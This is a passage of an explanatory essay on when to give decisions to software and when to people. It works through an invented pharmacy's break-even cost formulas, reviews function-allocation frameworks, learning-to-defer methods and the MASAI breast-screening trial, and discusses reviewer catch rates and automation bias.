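The cost calculation already requires fairly strong evidence before the pharmacy gives chemotherapy orders to the software, even without a separate rule that machines must beat people. Many people would want such a rule, and one reason is that the software's true error rate is uncertain. Suppose the rate is either 0.0008 or 0.0018. If it is 0.0008, the pharmacy loses $43.90 on every chemotherapy order it leaves with a pharmacist. If it is 0.0018, the pharmacy loses $156.10 on every order it gives to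 the software. The software is then the better choice only if the managers are at least 78% sure of the lower rate.

The managers can gather that evidence safely by running the software on live orders while pharmacists continue to make the decisions. But if the software's true rate is 0.0008, the pharmacists will let through one more harmful error than the software would for every 5,000 chemotherapy orders they check during that time. The patient's injury is as real as one the software causes, but nobody is likely to blame it on the decision to wait.

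Waiting for more certainty does much more harm when the current arrangement is bad. Suppose chemotherapy orders went out unchecked at night, with 10 harmful errors in every 1,000 orders. The software would let through 1.8 per 1,000 even at the upper bound of its error rate. Waiting to use it until that rate was more certain would allow at least eight more harmful errors per 1,000 orders, so the cautious choice is to use it.

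Another reason to demand more is that a single software fault can affect every order the system handles, whereas a pharmacist's slip usually affects one. The same average error rate can describe both patterns. A rate of 0.0008 could mean eight errors in each month's 10,000 orders, or none for almost ten years and then 960 in a single month. A test during the error-free years would miss the fault. The harm may also grow faster than the number of errors, since a hospital that can treat one overdose may be unable to treat fifty at once.

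Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use the trading firm Knight Capital as their example. On August 1, 2012, a configuration error in its new software reactivated old code, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped the system. Their model breaks the expected loss into three factors:

expected loss = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) × *E*[*S* | *H*].

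*P*(*F*) is the probability that the system fails. *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at a level of automation *A*, and *E*[*S* | *H*] is the average severity of that harm. The product of the first two is roughly the machine's error rate in the break-even formula. Separating them is useful because the pharmacy can reduce either one. At the new version's upper bound of 0.0018, for example, a simple guard that stopped 44% of the software's misses would lower the rate to what the formula allows for chemotherapy, provided the guard cost almost nothing.

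The model scores the level of automation from 0 to 1 on three features: who decides, how hard it is for people to override the system, and how slowly they detect a failure. The highest score is the overall level. A system that needs a person's approval scores only 0.5 for decision authority, but if nobody can override it afterwards, its overall score is 1. Srivastava and Sah then add the costs of automation and human oversight to the expected loss and look for the level with the lowest total. They show that this level falls as failures become more likely or more severe.

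Their Knight Capital figures are much less convincing. They assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 probability that a failure causes harm, then multiply these by the failure probability and set the result equal to the $440 million that Knight lost. This gives a failure probability of 0.98 per software release, which would mean that almost every release failed. They mistakenly treat the loss from one disaster as the average over all releases. They also estimate that faster shutdowns and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, but that depends on an assumed 0.15 probability of harm. They acknowledge that the model still needs empirical validation. It also assumes that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails, which they say may not hold if, for example, companies test highly automated systems more thoroughly.

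The managers can allow for repeated faults more simply by adding them to the software's error rate. The new version's observed rate is about 0.00022 below the limit for chemotherapy. If a fault would spoil 100 orders before anyone noticed, that margin covers one such fault in about 456,000 orders. If staff would notice after 10 orders, it covers one in about 46,000, so detecting faults ten times sooner helps as much as making them ten times rarer.

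Keeping the software out for fear of such a fault also leads to harm. At a true rate of 0.0008, leaving 500,000 orders with the pharmacists would result in 100 more harmful errors, as many as the fault would cause. Those errors would attract far less attention because they would be spread over years. People can also share a fault, as when a wrong figure in the table of maximum doses misleads every pharmacist who uses it.

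The software's errors may also be worse than the pharmacists', even if they are no more frequent. For example, it might miss a tenfold overdose that any pharmacist would spot, but catch the small deviations that tired pharmacists overlook. The remedy is to use separate losses, *L*ₘ for the machine's errors and *L*ₕ for the human's, and choose the machine when

*c*ₘ + *p*ₘ × *L*ₘ < *c*ₕ + *p*ₕ × *L*ₕ.

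At its observed error rate, the new version would be cheaper than pharmacists for chemotherapy as long as its average error cost less than about $255,000, or 27% more than a pharmacist's. If its average error cost 50% more than a pharmacist's, the pharmacists would be cheaper on average. But at 3 a.m. the typical pharmacist's error rate is 0.0014, which brings her total cost to $284 per order, compared with about $240 for software with those costlier errors. Waiting until the software's errors were no worse than a person's would therefore leave patients at night with the more harmful option.

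Much of the research literature doesn't weigh the two sides this way. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 123 sources for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. Nearly all the sources that discussed how to keep people in the loop held that only a human should decide in high-risk settings. The paper attributes this to machines' inability, so far, to develop and exercise judgement and expertise. That is a claim about performance, so it could be false for a particular task. If software let through a tenth as many chemotherapy errors as the pharmacists, requiring a human to decide would let 0.9 more harmful errors per 1,000 orders reach the pharmacy's patients. There may be moral or legal reasons to accept those extra errors, but the people who accept them should know how many there are.

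### Two charts and two checklists

Several published decision aids do not use this calculation. Applying four of them to refills and chemotherapy doses shows how much their answers depend on what they omit.

**Price's chart.** *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983), a report for the NRC, contains a chart that engineers often credit to Harold Price. The horizontal axis shows how well a human would do a task, and the vertical axis shows how well a machine would, both from unsatisfactory to excellent. Rating the two separately avoids assuming that machines are good at whatever people do badly. For instance, both are very good at slowly sorting objects by size, and neither is well suited to weighing many conflicting values.

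The machine performs better above the diagonal and the human below it. Regions along the axes mark where the machine's or the human's performance is unacceptable. Where these regions overlap, neither performs acceptably, and Pulliam and colleagues recommend redesigning the task or including it only as a last resort. They note that flying an aircraft would once have belonged there. In a band around the diagonal, where the human and the machine perform about equally well, they base the choice on other considerations, such as cost, workers' preferences and experience with proven designs.

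The pharmacy's refills fall in that band because both error rates are low, so the software gets them because it costs less. The software and the pharmacists each have the same error rate on chemotherapy as on refills, so chemotherapy would sit at the same point on the chart and also go to the software. The managers could prevent this by setting a stricter standard for chemotherapy. But if they required one error in 400,000, neither the software nor the pharmacists would meet it, and under the chart the task would have to be redesigned. Pulliam and colleagues deliberately give no numerical values for the boundaries because they think both kinds of performance are hard to measure.

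Price's chart therefore has the human axis that Sifakis's lacks, but no axis for criticality. The break-even formula needs both, together with the costs.

Pulliam and colleagues also warn that when a machine takes over a task, the operators may lose information they need for other work. The formula does not account for this effect. In a nuclear plant, a device that holds the coolant at a set level can respond to a small leak by drawing on the reserves. The operators may notice nothing until an alarm sounds, and then try to add coolant from reserves that have already run out. In the pharmacy, software that checked every refill could hide a pattern of wrong orders from one clinic. The managers should include such effects when they estimate the loss.

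**Cummings's chart of uncertainty.** Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, sorts tasks by the kind of thinking they require. She starts from three kinds of behaviour that the engineer Jens Rasmussen described, and adds expertise as a fourth. Her examples come from flying:

| Kind of behaviour | Example | Role of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Holding an aircraft's heading, altitude and speed | Best candidate, if the sensors are reliable |
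| Rule | Finding and following the procedure for an engine warning | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge | Deciding to land on the Hudson River after losing both engines in 2009 | Can organise and filter data for a person |
| Expertise | Judgement gained from handling many different failures | Can assist a person, whose reasoning is better |

Uncertainty rises from the top of the table to the bottom, and Cummings thinks people handle it better than machines do. Even a simple task is a poor candidate for automation if the machine can't sense its surroundings reliably. She also allows for a person and a machine to share a task. In the Hudson landing, the captain chose to land on the river, while the aircraft's control system calculated the best gliding speed and adjusted the aircraft to hold it.

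Checking a refill is mostly rule-following, so by this method the software could do it once somebody had tested the rules. A chemotherapy check is partly rule-following, such as recalculating the dose, and partly knowledge, such as judging whether a patient with failing kidneys can tolerate that dose. The software would gather the data and do the calculations, and the pharmacist would decide. The chart also applies to the weight typed in pounds, because a record that may contain wrong data is like an unreliable sensor.

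The chart leaves out the size of the loss, so chemotherapy would go to a pharmacist even if an error cost only $50. It also relies on a general judgement about what computers can do, and some of what Cummings wrote about that is now badly out of date. Her example of a recent breakthrough was a program that recognised cats in unlabelled images with 15.8% accuracy. The questions about uncertainty and reliable data are still useful, but the managers should use measured error rates to decide whether the pharmacist's judgement is better.

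**The delegability factors.** Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan set out to find what people want AI to do. Their framework in *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* has four factors:

- motivation, such as whether the person enjoys the task or wants to learn it
- difficulty, including the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill it requires
- risk, including who is accountable and how much harm a failure would do
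- trust in the machine's ability and in its alignment with the person's values, along with the need for explanations.

To test the framework, researchers asked people in the United States about 100 tasks and collected about ten responses for each. Respondents rated a task on the framework's factors and chose who should do it, on a scale from 1 (a person alone) to 4 (AI alone). No task's average rounded to 4.

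The survey didn't include pharmacy checks, but it did include some similar tasks. Planning treatment for flu averaged 2.4, between a person leading with AI help and AI leading with a person's help. Planning treatment for cancer averaged 1.6, and respondents also had less confidence in the machine's ability to do it. By analogy, people would probably accept a large role for software in refills, where the risk and difficulty are low and few pharmacists would miss the work, but would want a pharmacist in charge for chemotherapy.

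These answers show people's preferences, which may have little to do with what prevents more errors. The respondents knew nothing about how well the people or the machines actually performed. Confidence in the machine's ability had the strongest correlation with willingness to delegate, at 0.59 when respondents imagined asking someone else to do the task. None of the risk measures had a statistically significant correlation after correction for the number of tests, even though risk is half of the two-axis chart. Respondents also disagreed widely about the same task. The managers could still use the framework to anticipate where patients or staff are likely to object.

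**HAIF's table.** The most recent of the four aids comes closest to the two-axis chart. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, sets out a framework for teams that include AI. It rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, the consequence of an error, and the capability the AI has demonstrated on that type of task. A table then turns the ratings into one of four levels of autonomy:

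| Tier | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person does the work with help from the AI |
| 2 | The AI does the work, and a person reviews all of it before delivery |
| 3 | The AI does the work, and a person checks a sample afterwards |
| 4 | The AI works independently within set limits, with periodic audits |

A task can also be "AI-restricted", which means that the team doesn't use AI for it at all.

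Refills are well defined and easy to verify. If the managers rate the consequences of refills as low, the software gets tier 3 once its capability is established and tier 4 when it is mature. But the highest consequence category includes safety, and any medicine order arguably belongs there. The software would then get tier 2, and the pharmacy would pay a pharmacist to review each refill. The three categories are too coarse to show that one error costs 4,000 times as much as another.

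Chemotherapy gets at most tier 2, however few errors the software makes. This fits the break-even result for the first version, but for the new one it is stricter than requiring parity, because the software could not work alone at any error rate. The rule for a system with no record is stricter still, since it makes every high-consequence task AI-restricted. Capability ratings can rise only through evidence from lower tiers, so on a strict reading, a new chemotherapy checker could never earn a rating. Testing it on past orders would solve the problem without putting patients at risk.

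Bara also recommends waiting at least three work cycles before raising a system's autonomy from tier 1 to tier 2, five before tier 3 and eight before tier 4, while any team member can demote it at once. But counting cycles instead of cases can give a false sense of security. In his example, a software team delegates five unit tests in a two-week cycle. Eight cycles without an error would amount to only 40 tests, and by the 3/*n* rule the true error rate could still be as high as 7.5%.

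The framework usefully makes teams budget for checking. Bara suggests that review will take 30–60% of the effort at tier 2, and argues that teams tend to underestimate it because the AI works so quickly. The break-even formula should include review time in the machine's cost per case.

### Which of these aids anyone has validated

| Aid | Refills | Chemotherapy doses | Evidence behind the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
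| Break-even loss | Software | Pharmacist with the first version, unclear with the new one | Arithmetic, which depends on measured rates and losses |
| Chart in Pulliam and colleagues | Software, on cost | Software or a redesign, depending on what counts as acceptable | Engineering judgement |
| Cummings | Software, once somebody has tested the rules | Pharmacist, with the software preparing the data | Expert opinion |
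| *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* | Probably a large role for the software | Pharmacist in charge | A survey of preferences |
| Bara | Software, with samples or audits | Software, with a pharmacist reviewing every result | An illustrative example, with field studies still to come |

None of these sources compares the harm from using its method with the harm from relying on human judgement alone. Among the four published aids, the only systematic test is the survey, which tested whether the factors match people's preferences. Cummings herself describes allocation as "as much art as science".

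The lack of validation is an old problem. Price and Pulliam report in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems* that, while developing the nuclear method, they searched for and found "no instance of a proven methodology" for dividing functions between people and machines. In a separate study for the US Department of Defense, whose regulations required this step, they couldn't find one case where designers had carried it out systematically for a whole system. Their own procedure first assigns the functions that must go to a person or a machine, for example because a place is too dangerous for people or the response has to be faster than a human can manage. It uses decision aids to help divide the rest, but Price and Pulliam accept that those choices are still a matter of judgement.

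Dickerson and colleagues found that purely qualitative methods were still the most common four decades later, accounting for about 39% of their 123 sources. Another 24% were quantitative and 27% mixed the two, and the quantitative ones were not significantly newer. The NRC's current allocation guidance, from 2012, still rests mainly on a 1983 literature review that accompanied Pulliam and colleagues' report. Dickerson and colleagues doubt that methods from that time suit modern control rooms.

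A proper test of these aids would have some teams use one to allocate a set of tasks and others allocate the same tasks by their own judgement, then count the harmful errors and costs under each allocation. The break-even formula needs this test as much as the other aids do, because even though its arithmetic is sound, managers who estimate the losses and error rates badly could do worse with it than without it.

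## Sending easy cases to the machine and hard cases to people

The break-even calculation assigned all of the invented pharmacy's refills to the software. It assigned all the chemotherapy orders to pharmacists while the pharmacy had only the first version of the software. But orders of the same kind can vary widely in difficulty. A repeat of last month's chemotherapy dose for a patient whose weight and blood results haven't changed is much easier to check than a first dose for someone with failing kidneys. The managers could have the software decide the easy order and pass the hard one to a pharmacist, which researchers call deferral. This works only if the software can identify the orders it is likely to get wrong and the pharmacist does better on those.

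### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The engineer C. K. Chow gave the basic rule in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. A machine should decline to answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of declining, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. If *p* is the chance of an error in this particular case, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of declining, then answering costs *p* × *L* on average, and the machine should decline when

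*p* > *c* / *L*.

In the pharmacy, a pharmacist's check costs $4, so the software should defer a refill only if its chance of letting a harmful error through is above 8% ($4 divided by $50). For chemotherapy the limit is 0.002%, or one in 50,000, so the software would have to defer almost every order.

That is too cautious, because a cost of $4 leaves out the pharmacist's own errors. If *p*ₘ and *p*ₕ are the machine's and the human's chances of error on this order, the software should defer when

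*p*ₘ − *p*ₕ > *c* / *L*.

This applies the break-even formula to a single order. A pharmacist lets a harmful error through on one order in 1,000 (0.1%), so the limit for a chemotherapy order of average difficulty rises from 0.002% to 0.102%.

The hard part is knowing *p*ₕ for each order, since pharmacists also find some orders harder than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed a way to learn it from data, called learning to defer. A program studies past cases for which it has both the right answer and a person's answer, and learns which cases to hand over. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give the usual objective, which is to minimise the average of

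*g* × [machine wrong] + (1 − *g*) × [human wrong].

Here *g* is the probability that the machine keeps the case, and each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

A program trained this way may keep a case that Chow's rule would pass on. Suppose the software gets 10% of the orders for a newly launched drug wrong, and pharmacists get 15% wrong. The software has good reason to be unsure, but deferring would make things worse. (A specialist might do better than either.)

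Some methods train the machine and the deferral rule together, so that the machine can concentrate on the cases it will keep. The pair may do better, but the machine may be poor at the cases it learned to hand over, so the pharmacy couldn't safely let it work alone after the pharmacists went home. These methods also need a record of a person's answers to many past cases, which few employers have. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most of these methods, including most of the recent ones that allow for limited staff, learn the rule once, from old data.

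### An invented set of scans

A second invented example shows how much deferral can gain. A clinic has 1,000 scans, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard:

| | Scans | Machine's errors | Human's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 4 (0.5%) | 8 (1%) |
| Hard | 200 | 16 (8%) | 8 (4%) |
| All | 1,000 | 20 (2.0%) | 16 (1.6%) |

If the clinic had to choose one reader for the whole set, it should choose the human. But if it could send every easy scan to the machine and every hard one to the human, there would be 12 errors (1.2%), and the human would read 200 scans instead of 1,000.

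No machine sorts that well. Suppose it keeps 30% of the hard scans by mistake. On those 60 scans it makes 4.8 errors where the human would have made 2.4, so the total rises to 14.4, or 1.44%. If it keeps half of the hard scans, the total is 16, and the clinic is no more accurate than the human alone. It still saves a lot of work, since the human reads only 100 scans.

Wrongly deferring 100 easy scans to staff adds half an error, while letting the machine wrongly keep 100 hard ones adds four. As long as the staff have time to spare, the machine should defer any scan that isn't clearly easy or hard.

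The 1.44% is also optimistic, because it is correct only if the hard scans the machine keeps are typical hard scans. The machine keeps the scans on which its confidence is high, and some of its worst mistakes may be among them. If 12 of its 16 errors on hard scans were among the 60 it kept, the total would be 21.6 errors, or 2.16%, which is worse than using the machine for everything. The clinic therefore has to measure the error rate on the scans the machine keeps, because the machine's overall accuracy isn't enough to calculate it.

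### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Swedish researchers tested a related arrangement in a large randomised trial called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, or MASAI. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although the vast majority of women screened have no cancer. In MASAI, an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

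In the study that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists turned on after first reading the images without them. The radiologists could see every score and were told to recall women in the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

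The researchers randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and later excluded 19. The results below come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, except for the last three rows, which come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
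|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists working with the AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

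The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Some of these may be cancers that the radiologists overlooked. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 1.2 times as high, and the upper end of the interval fell just below that limit. This is good evidence that cutting second readings by more than half did no great harm, but it doesn't establish that the AI prevented interval cancers.

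The score separated the women well. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 participants, Lång and colleagues broke down the AI group's results by score:

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 |

The radiologists knew the scores and may have found fewer cancers in the low-scoring mammograms because they looked at those less carefully. That probably explains little of the pattern, because in earlier studies that applied the same version to old mammograms, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening also had a score of 10.

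MASAI does not show how well the AI would do alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also tested several changes at once. The AI group had fewer second readings, but its radiologists also saw the AI's scores and marks, which the comparison group's radiologists did not. The marks may have helped radiologists find some of the extra cancers, and a clinic that used the score only to decide who reads each mammogram might not find them.

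The trial also doesn't show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the three analyses included mortality or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, as an outcome. Overdiagnosis matters here because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the others would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may well help, but some might never have caused harm. Both kinds raise sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found.

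The radiologists all worked at one unit in Malmö, most had years of experience, and they used one make of mammography machine and one version of the AI. The 44% saving is in readings, not hours, so the saving in time is smaller if radiologists spend longer on a scan that nobody else will read.

### Letting the AI clear scans by itself

If the AI had cleared everyone with a score from 1 to 7, radiologists would have been spared another 30,464 of the 46,345 readings in that part of the trial, but the screening would have missed the six cancers they found in that group. The number of missed cancers might differ in practice, partly because the radiologists had information that isn't in the image. Of the 440 women they recalled with scores from 1 to 9, 114 had reported a symptom, such as a lump. A clinic that let the AI clear these scans would need another way to act on the symptoms women report.

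Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI screened 900 people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, without a specialist checking its results. The AI's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, which met the targets agreed in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease, a system with those figures would clear about 829 people and send 171 to a specialist. Thirteen of the people it cleared would have the disease, and 84 of those it referred would not. Whether the system is an improvement again depends on what would happen without it. If all 1,000 would see a specialist who missed five cases, the system does more harm. If half would go unexamined, about 50 cases would go undetected, and the system is much better. The trial's figures describe accuracy, so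 they don't show how many patients kept their sight.

Such a system saves work mostly by clearing cases, but these cases also carry most of the danger because nobody looks at them again. If the system flags a healthy person by mistake, a specialist can catch the error. A clinic that lets an AI clear scans should therefore choose the threshold based on how many sick people it would wrongly clear, and only then consider how much work it saves.

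### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

Deferral depends on the machine's stated confidence, which may not match its accuracy on unfamiliar cases. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of answers that agreed as a measure of confidence. On one set of mathematics problems this worked well for a very small model, but on medical questions it was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller 68%.

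In the simulations, a rule that took this agreement at face value did very badly on the medical questions. Its excess loss over the best possible rule was 20 to 65 times that of a method that learned from experts' answers. Both models were small by current standards. Stronger models would get more of the questions right, but their confidence could still be misleading on a new kind of case.

If the pharmacists see only the orders the software defers, nobody records such errors, and learning from the deferred cases can make this worse. A program that happens to do well on its first few orders of some type may overestimate its accuracy on that type, stop deferring those orders and never receive the answers that would correct it. Saketos and colleagues' method avoids this by assuming the worst about the program's accuracy at each confidence level until enough expert answers are available.

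A simpler precaution is for pharmacists to check a random sample of the orders the software kept. Errors in that sample are the most direct sign of trouble, especially if the software was confident in those decisions. An earlier sign is a rise in orders that differ from those in the original test, such as orders for new drugs, from a new clinic or with fields missing from the record. The managers can count these orders without knowing whether the software got them right, and can send them all to a pharmacist whatever confidence the software reports.

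### People who receive only hard cases

Deferral also changes the human's job. In the scan example, the human makes errors on 4% of the hard scans, but that figure comes from someone who also reads easy scans in between. If reading only hard scans all day raised the error rate to 6%, the human would make 12 errors instead of 8, and the total would be 16. Even perfect sorting would then be no more accurate than having the human read every scan.

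Most methods of learning to defer assume that people are equally reliable all day. Zhang and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 was typical. Their method counts the cases a person has handled and adjusts what it sends, so late in a session the machine may handle a hard case that would have gone to a fresh expert. In tests on four sets of images, the method was more accurate than four others at every division of the work tested.

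Zhang and colleagues simulated the experts, whose accuracy rose during a short warm-up, then fell as the cases added up, and did not recover until the next session. Hard images did not lower the simulated experts' accuracy or tire them any more than easy ones did. The results show that a deferral rule can account for fatigue that follows a known pattern, but not how reading only hard scans would affect a real radiologist.

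Concentrating the hard cases may also bring some benefit, because radiologists miss fewer cancers when cancers are common. In MASAI, one in 14 of the examinations with a score of 10 showed cancer. The researchers let the radiologists see the scores partly because of this effect, hoping that they would be more alert with high scores and raise fewer false alarms with low ones. Reading the examinations with scores from 1 to 7 was the dullest work, since radiologists found only about one cancer in every 5,000.

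To find out which effect is stronger, the clinic can plant scans with known answers at different points in the day. If the radiologists miss more of them or spend less time on each one late in a shift, they need breaks or a shorter list. Mixing in some easy scans may also help, although each one takes time the radiologists could have spent on a hard scan.

### More deferrals than the staff can handle

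If a clinic's radiologists can read 150 deferred scans a week and the machine sends them 200, the backlog grows by 50 a week. After three weeks, a new scan waits a full week. Long waits are the obvious sign of overload, but the staff may keep waits short by working faster. Shorter reviews, or a sudden rise in the share of machine suggestions that people accept, may mean that people have stopped checking, even if the changes look like efficiency.

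Saketos and colleagues work out what a machine should do when the expert is busy. They set a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.25 for an expert's review, so Chow's rule would have the machine defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. They then add a penalty for every question waiting in the queue. Even with an empty queue, the best rule defers only answers with less than about a 69% chance of being right, and this threshold falls as the queue grows, because each new deferral delays later ones.

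This is sensible if delay and error both do fairly little harm. In the pharmacy, the software would release riskier chemotherapy orders whenever the pharmacists are busy, which few managers would accept if they had thought about it. The formula can prevent this if the loss from an error is large enough, but a queue with a fixed limit can't, since in the model the machine has to decide cases itself once the queue is full. Saketos and colleagues also assume that the experts are always right. If reviewers make more mistakes as the queue grows, it makes sense to defer less, but slowing the intake or calling in help makes even more sense.

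### Setting the threshold when staff are limited

Suppose the clinic receives its 1,000 scans every week, and its radiologists have time to read 125 of them. Within the two groups there are further differences, and the clinic has measured them:

| Group | Scans | Machine's errors | Human's errors | Errors avoided per 100 scans deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 100 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Fairly hard | 100 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
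| Easy | 800 | 4 | 8 | −0.5 |

The managers can then set the threshold as follows:

1. Work out how many scans the radiologists can read properly in an ordinary week, allowing for breaks, leave and other duties. Here it is 125.
2. Reserve part of that time for checking scans the machine has kept. If they reserve 25 readings, 100 are left for deferred scans.
3. Have the machine and the radiologists read the same set of past scans with known outcomes, and group the results by the machine's score.
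4. For each group, calculate how many errors a deferral avoids. If some errors are worse than others, multiply by the loss, and if some scans take longer to read, divide by the time.
5. Defer the group with the largest benefit first and continue down the list until the time runs out, or until the next reading would cost more than the errors it avoids. The threshold goes at that point.
6. Try the threshold on new scans, including those from a busy week, and compare the result with the machine alone and the humans alone.
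7. Decide in advance what happens when too many scans arrive, and which ones must wait for a person however long the queue is.

In this example the machine defers the 100 very hard scans and keeps the rest, which gives 13 errors, or 1.3%. Deferring a random half of the hard scans took the same number of readings but gave an error rate of 1.6%, so choosing the right half gets most of the benefit of deferring them all. Deferring the fairly hard scans as well would take another 100 readings a week and prevent one more error. At $20 a reading, that would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than $2,000.

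A threshold expressed as a share of cases is often convenient because managers can match it to the staff available. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial that did this. Staff qualified to do MRI scans were scarce, so the researchers invited only women whose mammograms had looked normal but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%.

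The share of examinations that get the top score can differ from what the supplier intended. Transpara's makers calibrated it to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but in MASAI only 7.2% got one. A clinic that had planned for a tenth would have had more radiologists than it needed, and if the share had been higher than planned, it would have had too few. An update can also change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one program on the same kind of screening. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, against 87.1% for the older one, but both gave it to only about 45% of the interval cancers. The managers should repeat steps 3 to 6 after every update, even if the supplier describes it as an improvement.

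The radiologists' 25 checks each week show whether the threshold still works. The machine should make about 8 errors on the 900 scans it keeps each week, so after twelve weeks the radiologists will have checked 300 and should have found two or three errors. They would find seven or more by chance only about one time in 50. If they do, the managers will want to lower the threshold and defer more scans, but the radiologists have no time to read them. The managers then have to take in fewer scans, find more staff or accept the errors.

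## Having a person check the machine, or a machine check the person

Under deferral, either the software or a pharmacist handles each order. The invented pharmacy could also have both check the same order, one after the other. But the two together can let more errors through than the better one would alone.

### The catch rate a reviewer needs

Suppose a machine has an error rate of *p*ₘ, and a reviewer finds and stops a share *k* of its errors. That share is the reviewer's catch rate, and the error rate that remains is

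*p*ₘ × (1 − *k*).

The first version of the pharmacy's software has an error rate, *p*ₘ, of 0.0020. If a pharmacist reviews every order it has checked and catches 30% of its errors, the error rate falls to 0.0014. Her error rate when she checks orders alone, *p*ₕ, is only 0.0010, so the pharmacy would pay for two checks and get a worse result than from hers alone. To match that result, she has to catch at least 1 − *p*ₕ/*p*ₘ of the machine's errors, which is 50% here.

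For chemotherapy, where a harmful error costs $200,000, the catch rate matters far more than the price of the review:

| Who checks the chemotherapy order | Error rate | Total cost per order |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.0020 | $400.10 |
| Software, then a pharmacist who catches 30% | 0.0014 | $284.10 |
| Pharmacist alone | 0.0010 | $204.00 |
| Software, then a pharmacist who catches 90% | 0.0002 | $44.10 |

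The review is an improvement if the software would otherwise work alone, but it makes things worse if it replaces a pharmacist who used to check the orders herself. A manager who compares the second row only with the first will think the review is a success either way.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer never spoils a correct result. The new version of the software has an observed error rate of 0.0008, slightly lower than the pharmacist's. A reviewer who catches 30% of its errors lowers that rate by 0.00024. If she also turned more than one correct order in about 4,200 into a harmful one, the pharmacy would be safer without her review.

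### Shared blind spots and automation bias

A catch rate of 30% looks strangely low for someone who catches 90% of harmful errors when she checks orders herself. This may be partly because she and the software miss the same errors.

In an average month, 100 of the pharmacy's 10,000 orders arrive with a harmful error. The pharmacist alone would miss 10 of them, and the first version of the software misses 20. If her misses were unrelated to the software's, she would catch 90% of those 20 and leave only two. But both read the patient's weight from the same record, so a weight typed in pounds can mislead both, and both may struggle with a newly launched drug. In the worst case, the software's 20 misses include all 10 of the errors she would miss, so she catches only the other 10, or 50%.

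Shared blind spots can't push the catch rate below that. At 30%, 14 errors remain, and she would have caught at least four of them if she had checked the orders from scratch, so reviewing the software's answers has made her less careful.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes it along with some related problems. People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, which is called anchoring. People who have to approve a long series of requests also stop paying close attention to them. A pharmacist who sees "dose correct" beside an order may still recalculate the dose, but she may do it faster and may assume a small discrepancy is her own mistake.

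In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to monitor reliable machines. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared when they are most needed. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation.

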